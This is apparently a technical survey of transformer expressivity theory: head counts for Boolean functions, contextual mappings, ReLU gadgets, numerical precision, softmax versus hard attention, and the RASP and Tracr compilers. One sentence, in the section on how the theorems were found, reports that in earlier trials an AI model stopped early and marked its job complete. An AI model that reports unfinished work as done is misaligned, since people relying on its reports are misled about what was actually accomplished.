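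Exclusive-or is not linearly separable. An affine function $\theta_0 + \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$ that computed it would have to be positive on 10 and 01, and adding those two conditions gives $2\theta_0 + \theta_1 + \theta_2 > 0$. It would also have to be zero or negative on 00 and 11, which gives $2\theta_0 + \theta_1 + \theta_2 \le 0$, a contradiction. So no single head of the modular-addition model could compute parity.

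### Exclusive-or with two heads

Let $t$ be the number of ones among two bits. The score should be negative at $t = 0$, positive at $t = 1$ and negative at $t = 2$. A quadratic with roots halfway between these values does this:

$$P(t) = -\big(t - \tfrac12\big)\big(t - \tfrac32\big).$$

Heads produce ratios, not quadratics, but dividing by something positive leaves the signs alone. Divide by $(t+1)(t+2)$ and split the result into partial fractions:

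$$\frac{P(t)}{(t+1)(t+2)} = c + \frac{d_1}{t+1} + \frac{d_2}{t+2}.$$

For large $t$ the left side approaches $-1$, so $c = -1$. Multiplying both sides by $t+1$ and setting $t = -1$ gives $d_1 = -(-1.5)(-2.5)/1 = -3.75$. The same step at $t = -2$ gives $d_2 = -(-2.5)(-3.5)/(-1) = 8.75$. Hence

$$S(t) = -1 - \frac{3.75}{t+1} + \frac{8.75}{t+2}.$$

| Ones $t$ | First head | Second head | $S(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
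| 0 | −3.75 | 4.375 | −0.375 |
| 1 | −1.875 | 2.917 | 0.042 |
| 2 | −1.25 | 2.1875 | −0.0625 |

In the first head, before normalization, the query token has weight 1/3, each 0 has weight 1/3 and each 1 has weight 4/3, for a total of $t + 1$. The query token's value is −11.25 and the bits have value zero, so the head returns $-3.75/(t+1)$. In the second head, the corresponding weights are 1, 1/2 and 3/2, for a total of $t+2$, and the query token's value is 8.75, so the head returns $8.75/(t+2)$. The attention scores are the logarithms of these weights. As $t$ grows, the first head's output always rises and the second's always falls, so neither head computes exclusive-or by itself, and a probe of one head at a time would miss it.

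### From two bits to many

The recipe extends to every symmetric function, one that depends only on the number of ones. It uses a polynomial with one root between each pair of neighboring counts where the function changes value, divides it by as many positive factors as there are roots, and splits the result into partial fractions. The layer needs one head for each change in value.

Fewer heads are never enough. Multiplying $S$ by all its denominators gives a polynomial of degree at most $H$ with the same signs (after a tiny shift of the threshold if some score is exactly zero). Averaging this polynomial over all orderings of the bits leaves a polynomial in $t$ alone, still of degree at most $H$. This new polynomial must cross zero at every change, and it has at most $H$ roots. So the head complexity of a symmetric function equals its number of changes. Majority changes once, so it needs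 one head. "Exactly three ones" changes twice for any input longer than three bits, so two heads are enough however long the input is. Parity changes at every step and needs exactly $n$ heads.

Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, give a direct proof for parity that avoids the averaging. They expand the same polynomial completely. Each term is a product of $H$ factors, and each factor depends on at most one bit, so with $n-1$ heads every term is independent of at least one of the $n$ bits. They then sum the polynomial over all $2^n$ inputs, with a plus sign when the number of ones is odd and a minus sign when it is even. Flipping a bit that a term does not depend on reverses the sign without changing the term, so each term's contributions cancel and the total is zero. If the layer computed parity, the total would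 be positive, so $n-1$ heads are not enough.

The matching $n$-head constructions are exact, but they can be numerically fragile. Rajaraman and colleagues use the denominators $t+1, \dots, t+n$. For ten bits with seven ones, individual heads then contribute values of around 750,000 in magnitude, which cancel to a total of about 0.00000003. A network using ordinary 32-bit numbers would lose the answer to rounding. Other denominators may behave better, but this construction needs high precision, and the head-count theorems place no limit on precision.

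For functions that are not symmetric, the polynomial argument still gives a lower bound. The threshold degree of a function is the lowest degree of any polynomial with the right sign on every input, and the head complexity is never smaller. It can be larger. Viswanathan and colleagues give an example on ten bits, written as two groups of five signs $u_i$ and $v_i$, each $+1$ or $-1$. The function is 1 when

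$$\Big(\sum_i u_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i v_i\Big) - 3\sum_i u_i v_i > 0 .$$

The function has threshold degree 2, but two heads are not enough to compute it. With two heads, the polynomial is a sum of two products of affine functions, so the $5 \times 5$ matrix of its coefficients on $u_i v_j$ has rank at most 4. Getting all the signs right requires rank 5.

### How the theorems were found

OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol produced the normal form, the lower bound and the theorem on symmetric functions in one run of about nine and a half hours. Beforehand, the researchers spent much of their effort fixing the definition of the layer and the question. They then gave the model a single prompt, with instructions to try several different approaches, record which ones had stalled, and work for at least eight hours. It had no further help and no web search. In earlier trials, when the prompt only stated the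 goal, the model had stopped early and marked the job complete. Viswanathan and colleagues document a repeat run, in which the model had no access to an earlier run that had already reached the same results.

The model then took another 22 minutes to translate the core results into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A person still had to confirm that the formal statements meant the same as the English ones. The ten-bit function came from a separate search, which the researchers started because the main runs had found no such example. That search first produced a function on 128 bits, in under seven minutes, and the researchers then asked for smaller ones.

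Two other groups reached overlapping theorems within weeks. Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, leave out position codes but allow a more powerful classifier, a polynomial in the layer's output. They prove that the number of heads times the polynomial's degree must be at least the threshold degree, and that for symmetric functions any combination meeting this bound is enough. Parity on 100 bits can thus use 100 heads with a linear classifier or 10 heads with a polynomial of degree 10. With a linear classifier, their head count for symmetric functions matches that of Viswanathan and colleagues, who also show that position codes don't lower it.

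Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bounds let the vector for a bit depend on the bit and its position in any way, not only through a sum, and parity still needs $n$ heads. Three models with different position codes give the same number, so the result doesn't depend on how a proof encodes position, though it does depend on what comes after the attention layer.

### What can stand in for a head

Extra width and precision are poor substitutes for more heads. However wide the layer is, its answers depend on only about $4Hn$ numbers, the weight and value that each of its $H$ heads assigns to a 0 and to a 1 at each of the $n$ positions. Rajaraman and colleagues use a classical bound on the sign patterns of polynomials to show that a layer with $H$ heads can compute at most $2^{O(Hn^2)}$ different functions. There are $2^{2^n}$ functions on $n$ bits, so almost all of them need at least on the order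 of $2^n/n^2$ heads.

About $2^n$ heads are always enough. Each head can detect whether all the bits in a given set are 1, and any function on bits is a weighted sum of such detectors. To build a detector, the head gives a large attention weight to a 0 in the set, a small one to the query token, and a tiny one to a 1 in the set. The query token then attends mostly to itself exactly when the set contains no 0. As in the older theory of circuits, the counting argument gives no example of a hard function, and nobody has yet found a natural one that needs exponentially many heads.

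For some tasks extra width can replace a head, but the required increase is large. Hsu and Xu consider a layer whose output must let one linear classifier read the smallest number in a list and another read the largest. A single head can support either task alone with little width and precision. To support both, the product of its width and precision must grow roughly with the length of the list, or with the square root of the range of numbers if that is smaller. For 20,001 numbers between 1 and about 100 million, the product must be at least 10,000. With two heads, the one for the minimum needs a width of 148 with entries of $\pm 1$, and a similar one handles the maximum. The proof uses the fact that any assignment of attention weights to numbers contains a long increasing sequence of numbers along which the weights only rise or only fall. If the weights rise, the larger numbers obscure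 the minimum, and if they fall, the smaller numbers obscure the maximum. The head can prevent this only if many of its value vectors are nearly independent.

Adler gives a different reason for having several heads, which applies even when each token looks up only one other token. The key length summed over all heads must grow roughly in proportion to the number of stored relations divided by the embedding width. When the embedding width is much smaller than the vocabulary size, relations stored in the same head interfere, so the same total key length can store more relations when it is split among many small heads.

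With a feed-forward network after the attention layer, one head is enough to compute parity. The head averages the bits, as in the majority example, and the network uses about $n$ hidden units to apply a zigzag function that goes up and down once for every two counts. In an earlier note, *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, Hsu (2026) shows that for a fixed number of feed-forward layers, the number of heads times a fixed power of the network's width must grow almost in proportion to $n$, provided that the gap between accepting and rejecting scores shrinks no faster than a power of $n$. GPT-5.5 derived and wrote up this part of the note. A one-layer transformer of fixed size therefore fails on long inputs even with a feed-forward sublayer, as *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* proves in general. Adding a second layer is enough to fix this.

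### A distinct code for every token in every context

If the feed-forward network can be as large as necessary, the attention layer only has to make each input distinguishable from every other. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019) formalized this as a contextual mapping, which assigns a number to every token in every sequence so that no two numbers are the same, either within a sequence or between different ones. For example, the word "I" must get different numbers in "I am happy" and "I am Bob", because a network that processes each position separately could not otherwise give it different outputs. Averaging the tokens is not enough, since two sequences that differ in several words can have the same average.

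Yun and colleagues build the codes with many small steps called selective shifts. Suppose each token is a number $z$, and a hard-attention head scores position $j$ for position $k$ as $(z_k - b)z_j$. The head selects the largest number in the sequence if $z_k$ is above the threshold $b$, and the smallest if it is below. Two heads with slightly different thresholds give the same output for every token except those between the thresholds, where their outputs differ by the largest number minus the smallest. Subtracting one head's output from the other's gives a layer that changes only tokens with one particular value.

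For example, suppose the sequence is 1, 2, 4, and each layer adds ten times the difference between the largest and smallest values to one digit. The layer for 1 turns 1 into $1 + 10(4-1) = 31$. The sequence is now 31, 2, 4, so the layer for 2 turns 2 into $2 + 10(31-2) = 292$. The layer for 4 then turns 4 into $4 + 10(292-4) = 2884$. The last digit of 2884 is 4, and undoing the arithmetic recovers 292, then 31, then the original digits, so 2884 identifies the whole set. A final layer adds a multiple of 2884 to every token. *$O(n)$ Connections are Expressive Enough* (2020) and *Big Bird* (2020) use the same shifts to prove that each token needs to attend to only some of the others.

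The codes ignore order, so without position codes the theorem covers only functions for which reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. Trainable position codes remove this restriction. The full proof first replaces a continuous function with one that is constant on small cubes of side $\delta$, then computes that function with hard attention and simplified activations, and finally approximates those with softmax and ReLU. Each layer has two heads of size one and four hidden units, whatever the length of the text or the width $d$.

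The shifts need one attention layer for each possible token value, plus one more, for a total of $\delta^{-d} + 1$. At $\delta = 0.1$, that is 1,001 layers for width $d = 3$ and about ten billion for width 10. The feed-forward part must then attach an output to each code, and at width 3 the grid contains $10^{30}$ sequences of ten tokens.

Kajitsuka and Sato (2023), in *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?*, traced the large number of attention layers to the habit of treating softmax as an approximation to hard attention. They prove that a single hard-attention layer cannot produce a contextual mapping, with any number of heads, and that a single softmax head can. Let the query, key and value all be the number $z$ itself, and consider the token 1 in the sequences 1, 2, 5 and 1, 3, 5. Hard attention returns 5 in both cases.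 Softmax returns a weighted average in which every token leaves a trace:

$$\frac{1e^1 + 2e^2 + 5e^5}{e^1 + e^2 + e^5} \approx 4.79, \qquad \frac{1e^1 + 3e^3 + 5e^5}{e^1 + e^3 + e^5} \approx 4.70 .$$

The Boltzmann operator provably separates different sets of numbers if the numbers are far enough apart. Adding a multiple of its output to the token gives the code. To approximate continuous functions, the construction needs one feed-forward network before the head, to round the inputs, and one after it.

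Using fewer layers in this way can require greater numerical precision. For ten tokens, the lemma requires numbers more than 7.6 apart, and the separation it then guarantees between two outputs is at best about $10^{-29}$. The separation guaranteed for the complete head is far smaller, below $e^{-100{,}000{,}000}$ relative to the length of the token vectors for a vocabulary of 100 tokens. These are worst-case bounds, and trained networks may never come near them. When Kajitsuka and Sato trained a one-layer network of this restricted form to label names in news text, it reached 98.7 percent accuracy on its training data after 800 passes, although networks with three and six layers learned faster.

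Most of the weights are in the feed-forward network. To memorize $N$ sequences of $n$ tokens, the construction uses $4(s+d)$ weights in the attention layer and $d(2nN + d)$ in the feed-forward network, where $s$ is the head size and $d$ is the width. For a million sequences of 100 tokens at width 100 and head size 1, the attention layer has 404 weights and the feed-forward network has about 20 billion.

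### Why a size bound matters

In a universal approximation theorem, the network can be as large as needed for a given function, input length and tolerance. A lookup table with one entry for each input meets the same standard. The tolerance applies to the average error over all inputs, so the network may be badly wrong on a small region. Such a theorem cannot rank tasks by difficulty, because it holds for all of them.

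The general memorization construction and the zigzag construction can both compute parity on 20 bits with one head. The memorization construction treats parity as a list of $2^{20}$ sequences with their answers, and its feed-forward network needs about 42 million weights for each unit of width. The zigzag construction's feed-forward network has 20 hidden units.

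## Joining layers without losing exactness

A construction with several layers works only if each gadget's output is a usable input for the next. In the two-layer induction head, softmax left a slightly blurred copy of the predecessor between the layers. Longer chains must compute exactly with the values that heads retrieve and remove the blur before it grows, and the feed-forward sublayers do both.

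### Gadgets made of ReLU units

A hidden unit can output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - c)$, which is zero until $x$ reaches $c$ and then rises with slope 1. Adding such units, each times a constant, gives any continuous function of one variable with finitely many straight pieces, because each unit changes the slope at one bend. In the *Cookbook*, Yang and colleagues give the general recipe. If the function starts out as the line $a + s_0 x$ and its slope changes to $s_k$ at the bend $c_k$, for $k = 1, \dots, r$, then it equals

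$$a + s_0 x + \sum_{k=1}^{r} (s_k - s_{k-1})\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - c_k).$$

A comparison such as "is $x$ greater than 0?" jumps from 0 to 1, and a ReLU network cannot jump because its output is continuous. It can only rise steeply:

$$\mathrm{step}_\epsilon(x) = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \epsilon)}{\epsilon}.$$

This is exactly 0 for $x \le 0$ and exactly 1 for $x \ge \epsilon$, but it is wrong in between. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, for example, an input of 0.03 gives 0.3, so an author who uses the step has to prove that no input falls between 0 and $\epsilon$. A test for $x = 0$ works the same way, with a tent-shaped function that is 1 at zero and 0 for $|x| \ge \epsilon$.

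An if-then choice needs two hidden units. For $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1 and a flag $p$ that is 0 or 1,

$$\mathrm{if}(p, x, y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + p - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - p).$$

When $p = 1$, the second term is zero and the first is $x$. When $p = 0$, the first term is zero and the second is $y$. The flag $p$ has to be exactly 0 or 1. With $p = 0.5$, $x = 0.8$ and $y = 0.9$, the result is 0.7, which is neither $x$ nor $y$.

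The simplest recipe for a Boolean function of $m$ bits uses one hidden unit for each of the $2^m$ possible inputs. The unit adds the bits that should be 1, subtracts the bits that should be 0, and subtracts one less than the number of bits that should be 1. After the ReLU, it outputs 1 on its own input and 0 on all others. The second matrix adds up the units for the inputs on which the function is 1. For exclusive-or this gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. A function of ten bits can take up to 1,024 units, so the recipe suits small functions.

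The product of two stored numbers is not piecewise linear, so ReLU units can only approximate it. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many models use, gives a compact approximation:

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\,\big[\mathrm{GELU}(x+y) - \mathrm{GELU}(x) - \mathrm{GELU}(y)\big] \approx xy,$$

with an error of at most $(|x|+|y|)^3/4$. For $x = y = 0.1$ this bound is 20 percent of the product, and for $x = y = 0.01$ it is 2 percent, so it helps to shrink the inputs first.

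### Connecting the gadgets

Most constructions write into blank coordinates, but sometimes an author wants to overwrite a block. Extra hidden units can then subtract the old contents from the residual stream:

$$x + \big[f(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\big] = f(x).$$

This costs two hidden units per coordinate, and it lets a long construction reuse scratch space.

Serial composition stacks one network on top of another, and the routing lemma makes the upper network read the block where the lower one wrote. Parallel composition gives two networks of widths $d_1$ and $d_2$ separate coordinates in a stream of width $d_1 + d_2$ and sets every weight that would connect them to zero. If one network is shallower, layers with all-zero weights make up the difference, since they leave the residual stream unchanged. Yang and colleagues state the parallel rule only for networks without layer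 normalization, which divides all coordinates by one standard deviation, so the values in one block affect those in the other.

A bracket checker shows the parts working together. A string of brackets is well nested if no prefix has more closing than opening brackets and the totals are equal. The *Cookbook* gives a network with two layers and width four. The embedding writes $+1$ for an opening bracket and $-1$ for a closing one. With a causal mask, a uniform head in the first layer writes $B_i/i$, where $B_i$ is the number of opening minus closing brackets so far. The feed-forward sublayer writes the error signal $E_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(-B_i/i)$, which is positive only where closing brackets are ahead. A uniform head in the second layer averages these signals into $t_i$. The string is well nested exactly when $B_n/n$ and $t_n$ are both zero at the last position. The string)( fails:

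| Position $i$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Balance $B_i/i$ | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Error signal $E_i$ | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Average error $t_i$ | 0 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/12 |

### The price of a gap of 1/n

The bracket network is exact, but its answer is hard for another gadget to use. A nonzero $B_n/n$ can be as small as $1/n$, and a nonzero $t_n$ as small as $1/n^2$. Turning $t_n$ into exactly 0 or 1 takes a step with $\epsilon = 1/n^2$, and the formula for the step contains the weight $1/\epsilon = n^2$, which is a million for a thousand brackets. If the network's weights do not depend on length, the test for zero has to be done outside the network.

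The same difficulty affects every average of $n$ bits. Its possible values are $0, 1/n, 2/n, \dots, 1$, so telling them all apart takes at least $\log_2(n+1)$ bits of precision. Mapping two neighboring values to outputs a fixed distance apart takes a slope of order $n$. With a fixed number of layers and no normalization, that slope requires weights that grow with $n$. If the slope is split evenly across three layers, each must still supply a factor of about $n^{1/3}$.

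In *Simulating Hard Attention*, Yang and colleagues treat this as a problem of composability. They cite a parity network by Chiang and Cholak that is correct at every input length, but whose accepting and rejecting outputs get closer together as the input grows. Its output therefore can't be used as input to a gadget that requires a 0 or a 1.

### Following an error through depth

Suppose each layer multiplies an incoming error by at most $K$. After $L$ layers, an initial error $\delta$ can grow to $K^L\delta$, and each layer may add its own error. With $K = 10$, no initial error and a new error of 0.01 per layer, the total can reach 0.01 after one layer, 0.11 after two and 1.11 after three, by which point a stored bit is unreadable.

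The proven bounds on $K$ are large. For a feed-forward sublayer with hidden width $d$ and no weight above 1 in size, Yang and colleagues prove a factor of $d^2 + 1$. At width 12 the factor is 145, which allows an error to grow about nine-trillionfold across six such sublayers. Real growth may be much smaller, but a proof has to cover the worst case. Attention adds another factor because the scale that sharpens the softmax also multiplies any error in the scores. A larger scale still helps, because stray attention weight falls exponentially with the scale, while in a network of fixed depth the magnification grows only as a power of it.

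If the stored values are bits, a rounding step resets the error:

$$r(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x - \tfrac14\big) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x - \tfrac34\big).$$

Rounding turns every value up to 1/4 into exactly 0 and every value from 3/4 upward into exactly 1. In the example with $K = 10$, rounding after every layer keeps the error at 0.01 or less at any depth, so we can check one layer at a time in the proof.

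*Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) also allows three values, using vectors with entries $-1$, 0 and 1. It proves that a head needs to put only a little more than 2/3 of its attention weight on the target. Each entry of the output is then above 1/3 if the target's entry is 1, below $-1/3$ if it is $-1$, and between the two if it is 0, so a feed-forward sublayer can restore the exact vector.

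Rounding takes a large network when there are many possible values. Yang and colleagues show that a ReLU network with $\ell$ layers of width $m$ can round to $p$ bits only if $(2m)^\ell \ge 2^p$, because each of the $2^p$ results needs its own straight piece. For 20 bits, two layers must have a width of at least 512. A feed-forward network of fixed size therefore cannot round the numbers in constructions that store them with about $\log n$ bits as $n$ grows.

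### Layer normalization as obstacle and tool

Storing each number next to its negative keeps the mean at zero, but normalization can still rescale the vector by a different factor at each position. A feed-forward sublayer without constant terms still works, because multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number without changing any signs. The rounding step has fixed thresholds at 1/4 and 3/4, so rescaling breaks it. One remedy is to write false as $(+1, -1)$ and true as $(-1, +1)$. If all coordinates use this code, every vector has mean 0 and variance 1, and normalization with $\varepsilon = 0$ leaves it unchanged.

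Normalization can also enlarge small signals. Suppose a network compares two counts by subtracting one average from the other, and the result is 0.001. Stored as $(0.001, -0.001)$, it has a standard deviation of 0.001, so normalization with $\varepsilon = 0$ turns it into $(1, -1)$. But normalization acts on the whole vector. If the vector also contains 1 and −1, the standard deviation is about 0.71, and the small entry comes out as 0.0014. The *Cookbook* therefore first clips every coordinate to the range from $-\delta$ to $\delta$, where $\delta$ is the size of the smallest signal:

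$$\mathrm{clip}_\delta(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + \delta) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \delta) - \delta .$$

After clipping, every coordinate is $\pm\delta$, and normalization makes it $\pm 1$, so each coordinate keeps only its sign. Some authors avoid this loss by adding a matrix that selects which coordinates to normalize, but standard models have no such matrix.

The enlargement depends heavily on setting $\varepsilon = 0$. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, normalization can enlarge a signal by a factor of at most $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, about 316. The pair $(0.001, -0.001)$ then becomes roughly $(0.30, -0.30)$, and signals from longer inputs remain even smaller.

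### When softmax can stand in for hard attention

Many constructions assume hard attention. When *Counting Like Transformers* appeared in April 2024, nobody knew whether softmax attention could simulate averaging hard attention. Later that year, *Simulating Hard Attention* gave conditions under which it can.

Part of the proof uses temporal logic, whose formulas, such as "the previous symbol is 1", are true or false at each position of a string. Each subformula gets its own coordinate. Each layer fills a new coordinate using those already filled, and a rounding step makes the result exactly 0 or 1. To decide whether $\phi$ has been true since $\psi$ was last true, for instance, a head attends to the latest position where $\phi$ is false or $\psi$ is true, and returns whether $\phi$ and $\psi$ are both true there. The table lists the requirements for softmax to imitate different kinds of hard-attention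 computation.

| Computation | Scale | Position codes |
|---|---|---|
| Previous, next, since, until | $n$ | $i/n$, $(-1)^i$ |
| Previous and since, with a causal mask | $i^2$ | $(-1)^i$ |
| Counts and comparisons of counts | $n$ | $i$, $i^2$, $1/i$, $1/(n-i+1)$ |
| Any average-hard network with margin $\gamma$ and bounded inputs | order $\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{n}{\gamma}$ | unchanged |

The operators in the first row can express every language that masked networks with unique hard attention and no position codes can recognize. For that row and for general counting, Hahn's lemma implies that some quantity must grow like $n$ to keep accepting and rejecting outputs a fixed distance apart.

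The last row covers networks whose intermediate values can be any numbers, so rounding can't remove errors and they build up with depth. With a fixed margin, the scale is $\log n$, which *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) uses as a standard tool. For balanced brackets of several types, however, the known construction has a margin of order $1/n^3$, so it needs a scale of order $n^3 \log n$. At a thousand tokens, $n^3 \log n$ is about seven billion.

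### What a fixed number of bits changes

Real hardware stores every number in a fixed number of bits. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) models this by rounding the result of every operation to a number in a finite set, so the order in which numbers are added can change their sum.

Rounding sometimes helps, because softmax becomes exactly hard once the weights on lower-scoring positions round to zero. In the setting of *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025), this happens when the length $N$ reaches $2^{p/\gamma}$, with $p$ bits of precision and a score margin of $\gamma$. With 8 bits, a margin of 1 requires a length of 256, and a margin of 1/2 requires 65,536.

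The same rounding breaks averages. When a head attends uniformly to enough positions, each weight rounds to zero, so only a bounded number of positions can receive attention at once. Even checking whether an A has appeared before the current position becomes difficult, because a head that attends equally to all earlier A's outputs zero when there are too many. Li and Cotterell (2025) solved this with two layers in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*. The table shows their solution in the extreme case where a head can attend to only one position at a time.

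| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an A here? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First head: was there an earlier A? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A here, and first head outputs 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second head: was there an earlier 1 in the row above? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either head outputs 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first head fails at positions 4 and 5, each of which has two earlier A's. The third row marks only the A's where the first head still works, so it never contains more marks than a head can handle. The second head attends to those marks, and the last row is correct at every position.

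Li and Cotterell prove that questions of this kind, combined with "and" and "not", are all that such networks can express. Their theorem covers softmax networks with fixed precision, no position codes, and a mask that lets each position attend only to earlier ones. Equivalently, these networks recognize exactly the languages of finite automata that never return to a state they have left. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string while moving between a fixed number of states. The networks therefore cannot decide whether a string of a's and b's ends in an a, because an automaton for that task has to switch back and forth between states. Trained networks reached 100 percent accuracy on longer strings for languages inside the class, but kept making errors on languages outside it, whatever the learning rate or random seed.

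Unique hard attention can decide how a string ends, so softmax attention with fixed precision and no position codes is weaker. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) proves that unique hard attention can simulate every fixed-precision softmax transformer with bounded position codes, so adding such codes does not make softmax the stronger of the two. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention* shows that adding heads restricted to the last $k$ positions lets Li and Cotterell's networks check properties of the last $k$ steps, and so identify the final symbol.

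Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026), in *Every Bit Counts*, study a task in which one softmax layer checks whether two bit strings are equal. For every $p$, they give a version that a layer can solve with $p$ bits of fixed-point precision but that no layer can solve with $p - 1$. In the construction, the numerator of the softmax average compares the first halves of the strings and the denominator compares the second halves. They suggest that this explains why accuracy falls when engineers compress models, citing a drop from 84.06 to 79.61 percent on a set of language tasks after compression to 8 bits. The connection is weak, because those tasks test similarity of meaning rather than exact equality, and the models have many layers.

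### Precision, uniformity and their trade-offs

Unlimited precision is a generous assumption because it lets a single number store a whole text in its digits. Many proofs instead assume about $\log n$ bits, because that is enough to count positions in a text of length $n$.

Uniformity restricts what may change with length. The *Cookbook* allows position codes and precision to depend on $n$, and it allows the weights to depend on a maximum length $N$ if the author states how the number of weights grows. It suggests that weights and codes count as easy to compute if they can be computed in time polynomial in $\log N$. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) points out that a network whose width grows with length is a separate network for each length. It also finds that extra precision can add more power than extra width. Width still helps, though. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that,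 at constant precision, a width polynomial in $n$ is enough to compute everything in AC⁰.

In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) use a larger network so that it needs less numerical precision. They first build a hard-attention network whose residual stream contains only −1, 0 and 1, with positions written in binary, one bit per coordinate. The attention scores are well separated, so softmax can replace hard attention without enormous weights, and rounding does no harm.

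The network simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing each step as a token and reading it back (a chain of thought). Merrill and Sabharwal (2024), Li and colleagues (2024) and Jiang and colleagues (2026) had done the same under other assumptions. The table shows how the requirements grow with the number of steps $t$.

| Construction | Depth | Width | Precision | Tokens written | Attention |
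|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | constant | constant | $\log t$ | $t$ | hard |
| Li and colleagues | constant | $\log t$ | constant | $t \log t$ | softmax |
| Jiang and colleagues | constant | constant | $t$ | exponential in $t$ | softmax |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | $\log t$ | $\log t$ | $\log\log t$ | $t$ | softmax |

None of these constructions is best on every measure. Li and colleagues' construction needs position codes made for the specific problem, which push the number of parameters above $t$. Among the softmax networks, only Jiang and colleagues' stays the same at every length, but it has an exponential slowdown.

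Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is enough for their network up to contexts of around $10^{38}$ tokens. Rounding can break the earlier $\log t$-precision constructions at short lengths, even with 32 bits. They also trained small models to solve Sudokus by writing out a search, and these models failed once the text became too long. On this task, larger models handled longer texts, while moving from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference.

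### RASP and Tracr

Assembling matrices by hand becomes unmanageable after a few layers. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP in 2021, in *Thinking Like Transformers*, as a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. A variable holds one value per position. Ordinary arithmetic and logic apply at each position separately, like a feed-forward sublayer. The operation `select` compares keys with queries and returns a table of which positions each position attends to, and `aggregate` averages values over the selected positions. Together they act as a hard-attention head. The majority function takes four lines:

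```
ones  = (tokens == "1")
every = select(1, 1, ==)
share = aggregate(every, ones)
major = (share > 1/2)
```

The second line compares 1 with 1 everywhere, so every position selects all positions. The third line then gives the fraction of ones.

Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, compiles programs in a version of RASP into weights. It first represents the program as a graph of operations, then lists every value each variable can take, given the alphabet and a maximum input length. For `share`, these values are the fractions $k/m$ for all lengths $m$ up to the maximum, and the compiler places its thresholds between them. Next it turns each operation into a block of weights. A `select` becomes a query-key matrix with a 1 for each pair of values that passes the test, multiplied by a large constant so that softmax is nearly hard. Finally, Tracr assigns the blocks to layers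 in order of dependency, gives each variable its own coordinates, and combines the matrices. The majority program needs two layers. The first computes `ones` in its feed-forward sublayer and leaves its attention unused, and the second computes `share` and `major`. The hand-built network needed only one layer because its embedding already stored the bit as a number and its classifier made the comparison.

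Other tools extend the idea. *Counting Like Transformers* introduced C-RASP, a variant of RASP restricted to operations that softmax attention can simulate. Brösamle and Eckstein compile Turing machines into PyTorch, a neural-network library, and test the results on random machines. In *Transformers Are Efficient Compilers, Provably*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed Cybertron, a language with a richer type system than RASP's, so that a type-correct program can form a large part of a proof. They use it to show that hard-attention transformers can parse a small C-like language, match names to definitions and check types. If nesting is bounded, the number of parameters grows only logarithmically with the length of the code. ALTA, a later compiler in the style of Tracr, adds loops.

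Tracr's networks are transformers, but they omit much of what current models contain. They have no layer normalization, use ReLU where recent models mostly use gated activations, and give each position its own code where recent models rotate queries and keys. A RASP selector either includes a position or leaves it out, so programs cannot use the uneven weights that softmax produces. Compiled networks are also wide and sparse because every variable has separate coordinates, while trained networks tend to store many features in overlapping directions.

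## How exponents grow from layer to layer

In the constructions so far, growth from one layer to the next was a problem that rounding kept in check. Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020) make use of growth in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*. Their network computes the inner product of two vectors from different halves of the input and raises it to a power that triples with every added layer. They needed this construction for a theorem about separation rank, and its proof is also a good example of using a short recurrence to track one quantity through any number of layers.

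The network is simpler than a transformer. It uses linear attention and has no ReLU, layer normalization or skip connections. Skip connections add a layer's input to its output, which creates the residual stream. Without them, each layer's output replaces the vector at each position, so anything a later layer needs has to pass through the value matrices.

### Three copies of the input per layer

Leaving out the scaling of the scores, one layer computes

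$$y_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big(W_Q^h x_i \cdot W_K^h x_j\big)\, W_O^h W_V^h x_j .$$

The input appears three times, in the query, the key and the value, so every term is a product of three input entries. The second layer multiplies three cubic polynomials, which gives degree 9, and $L$ layers give degree $3^L$. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024) use algebraic geometry to reach the same degree in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*. Every term has exactly this degree, so doubling all the input entries of a five-layer network multiplies its output by $2^{243}$, or about $10^{73}$.

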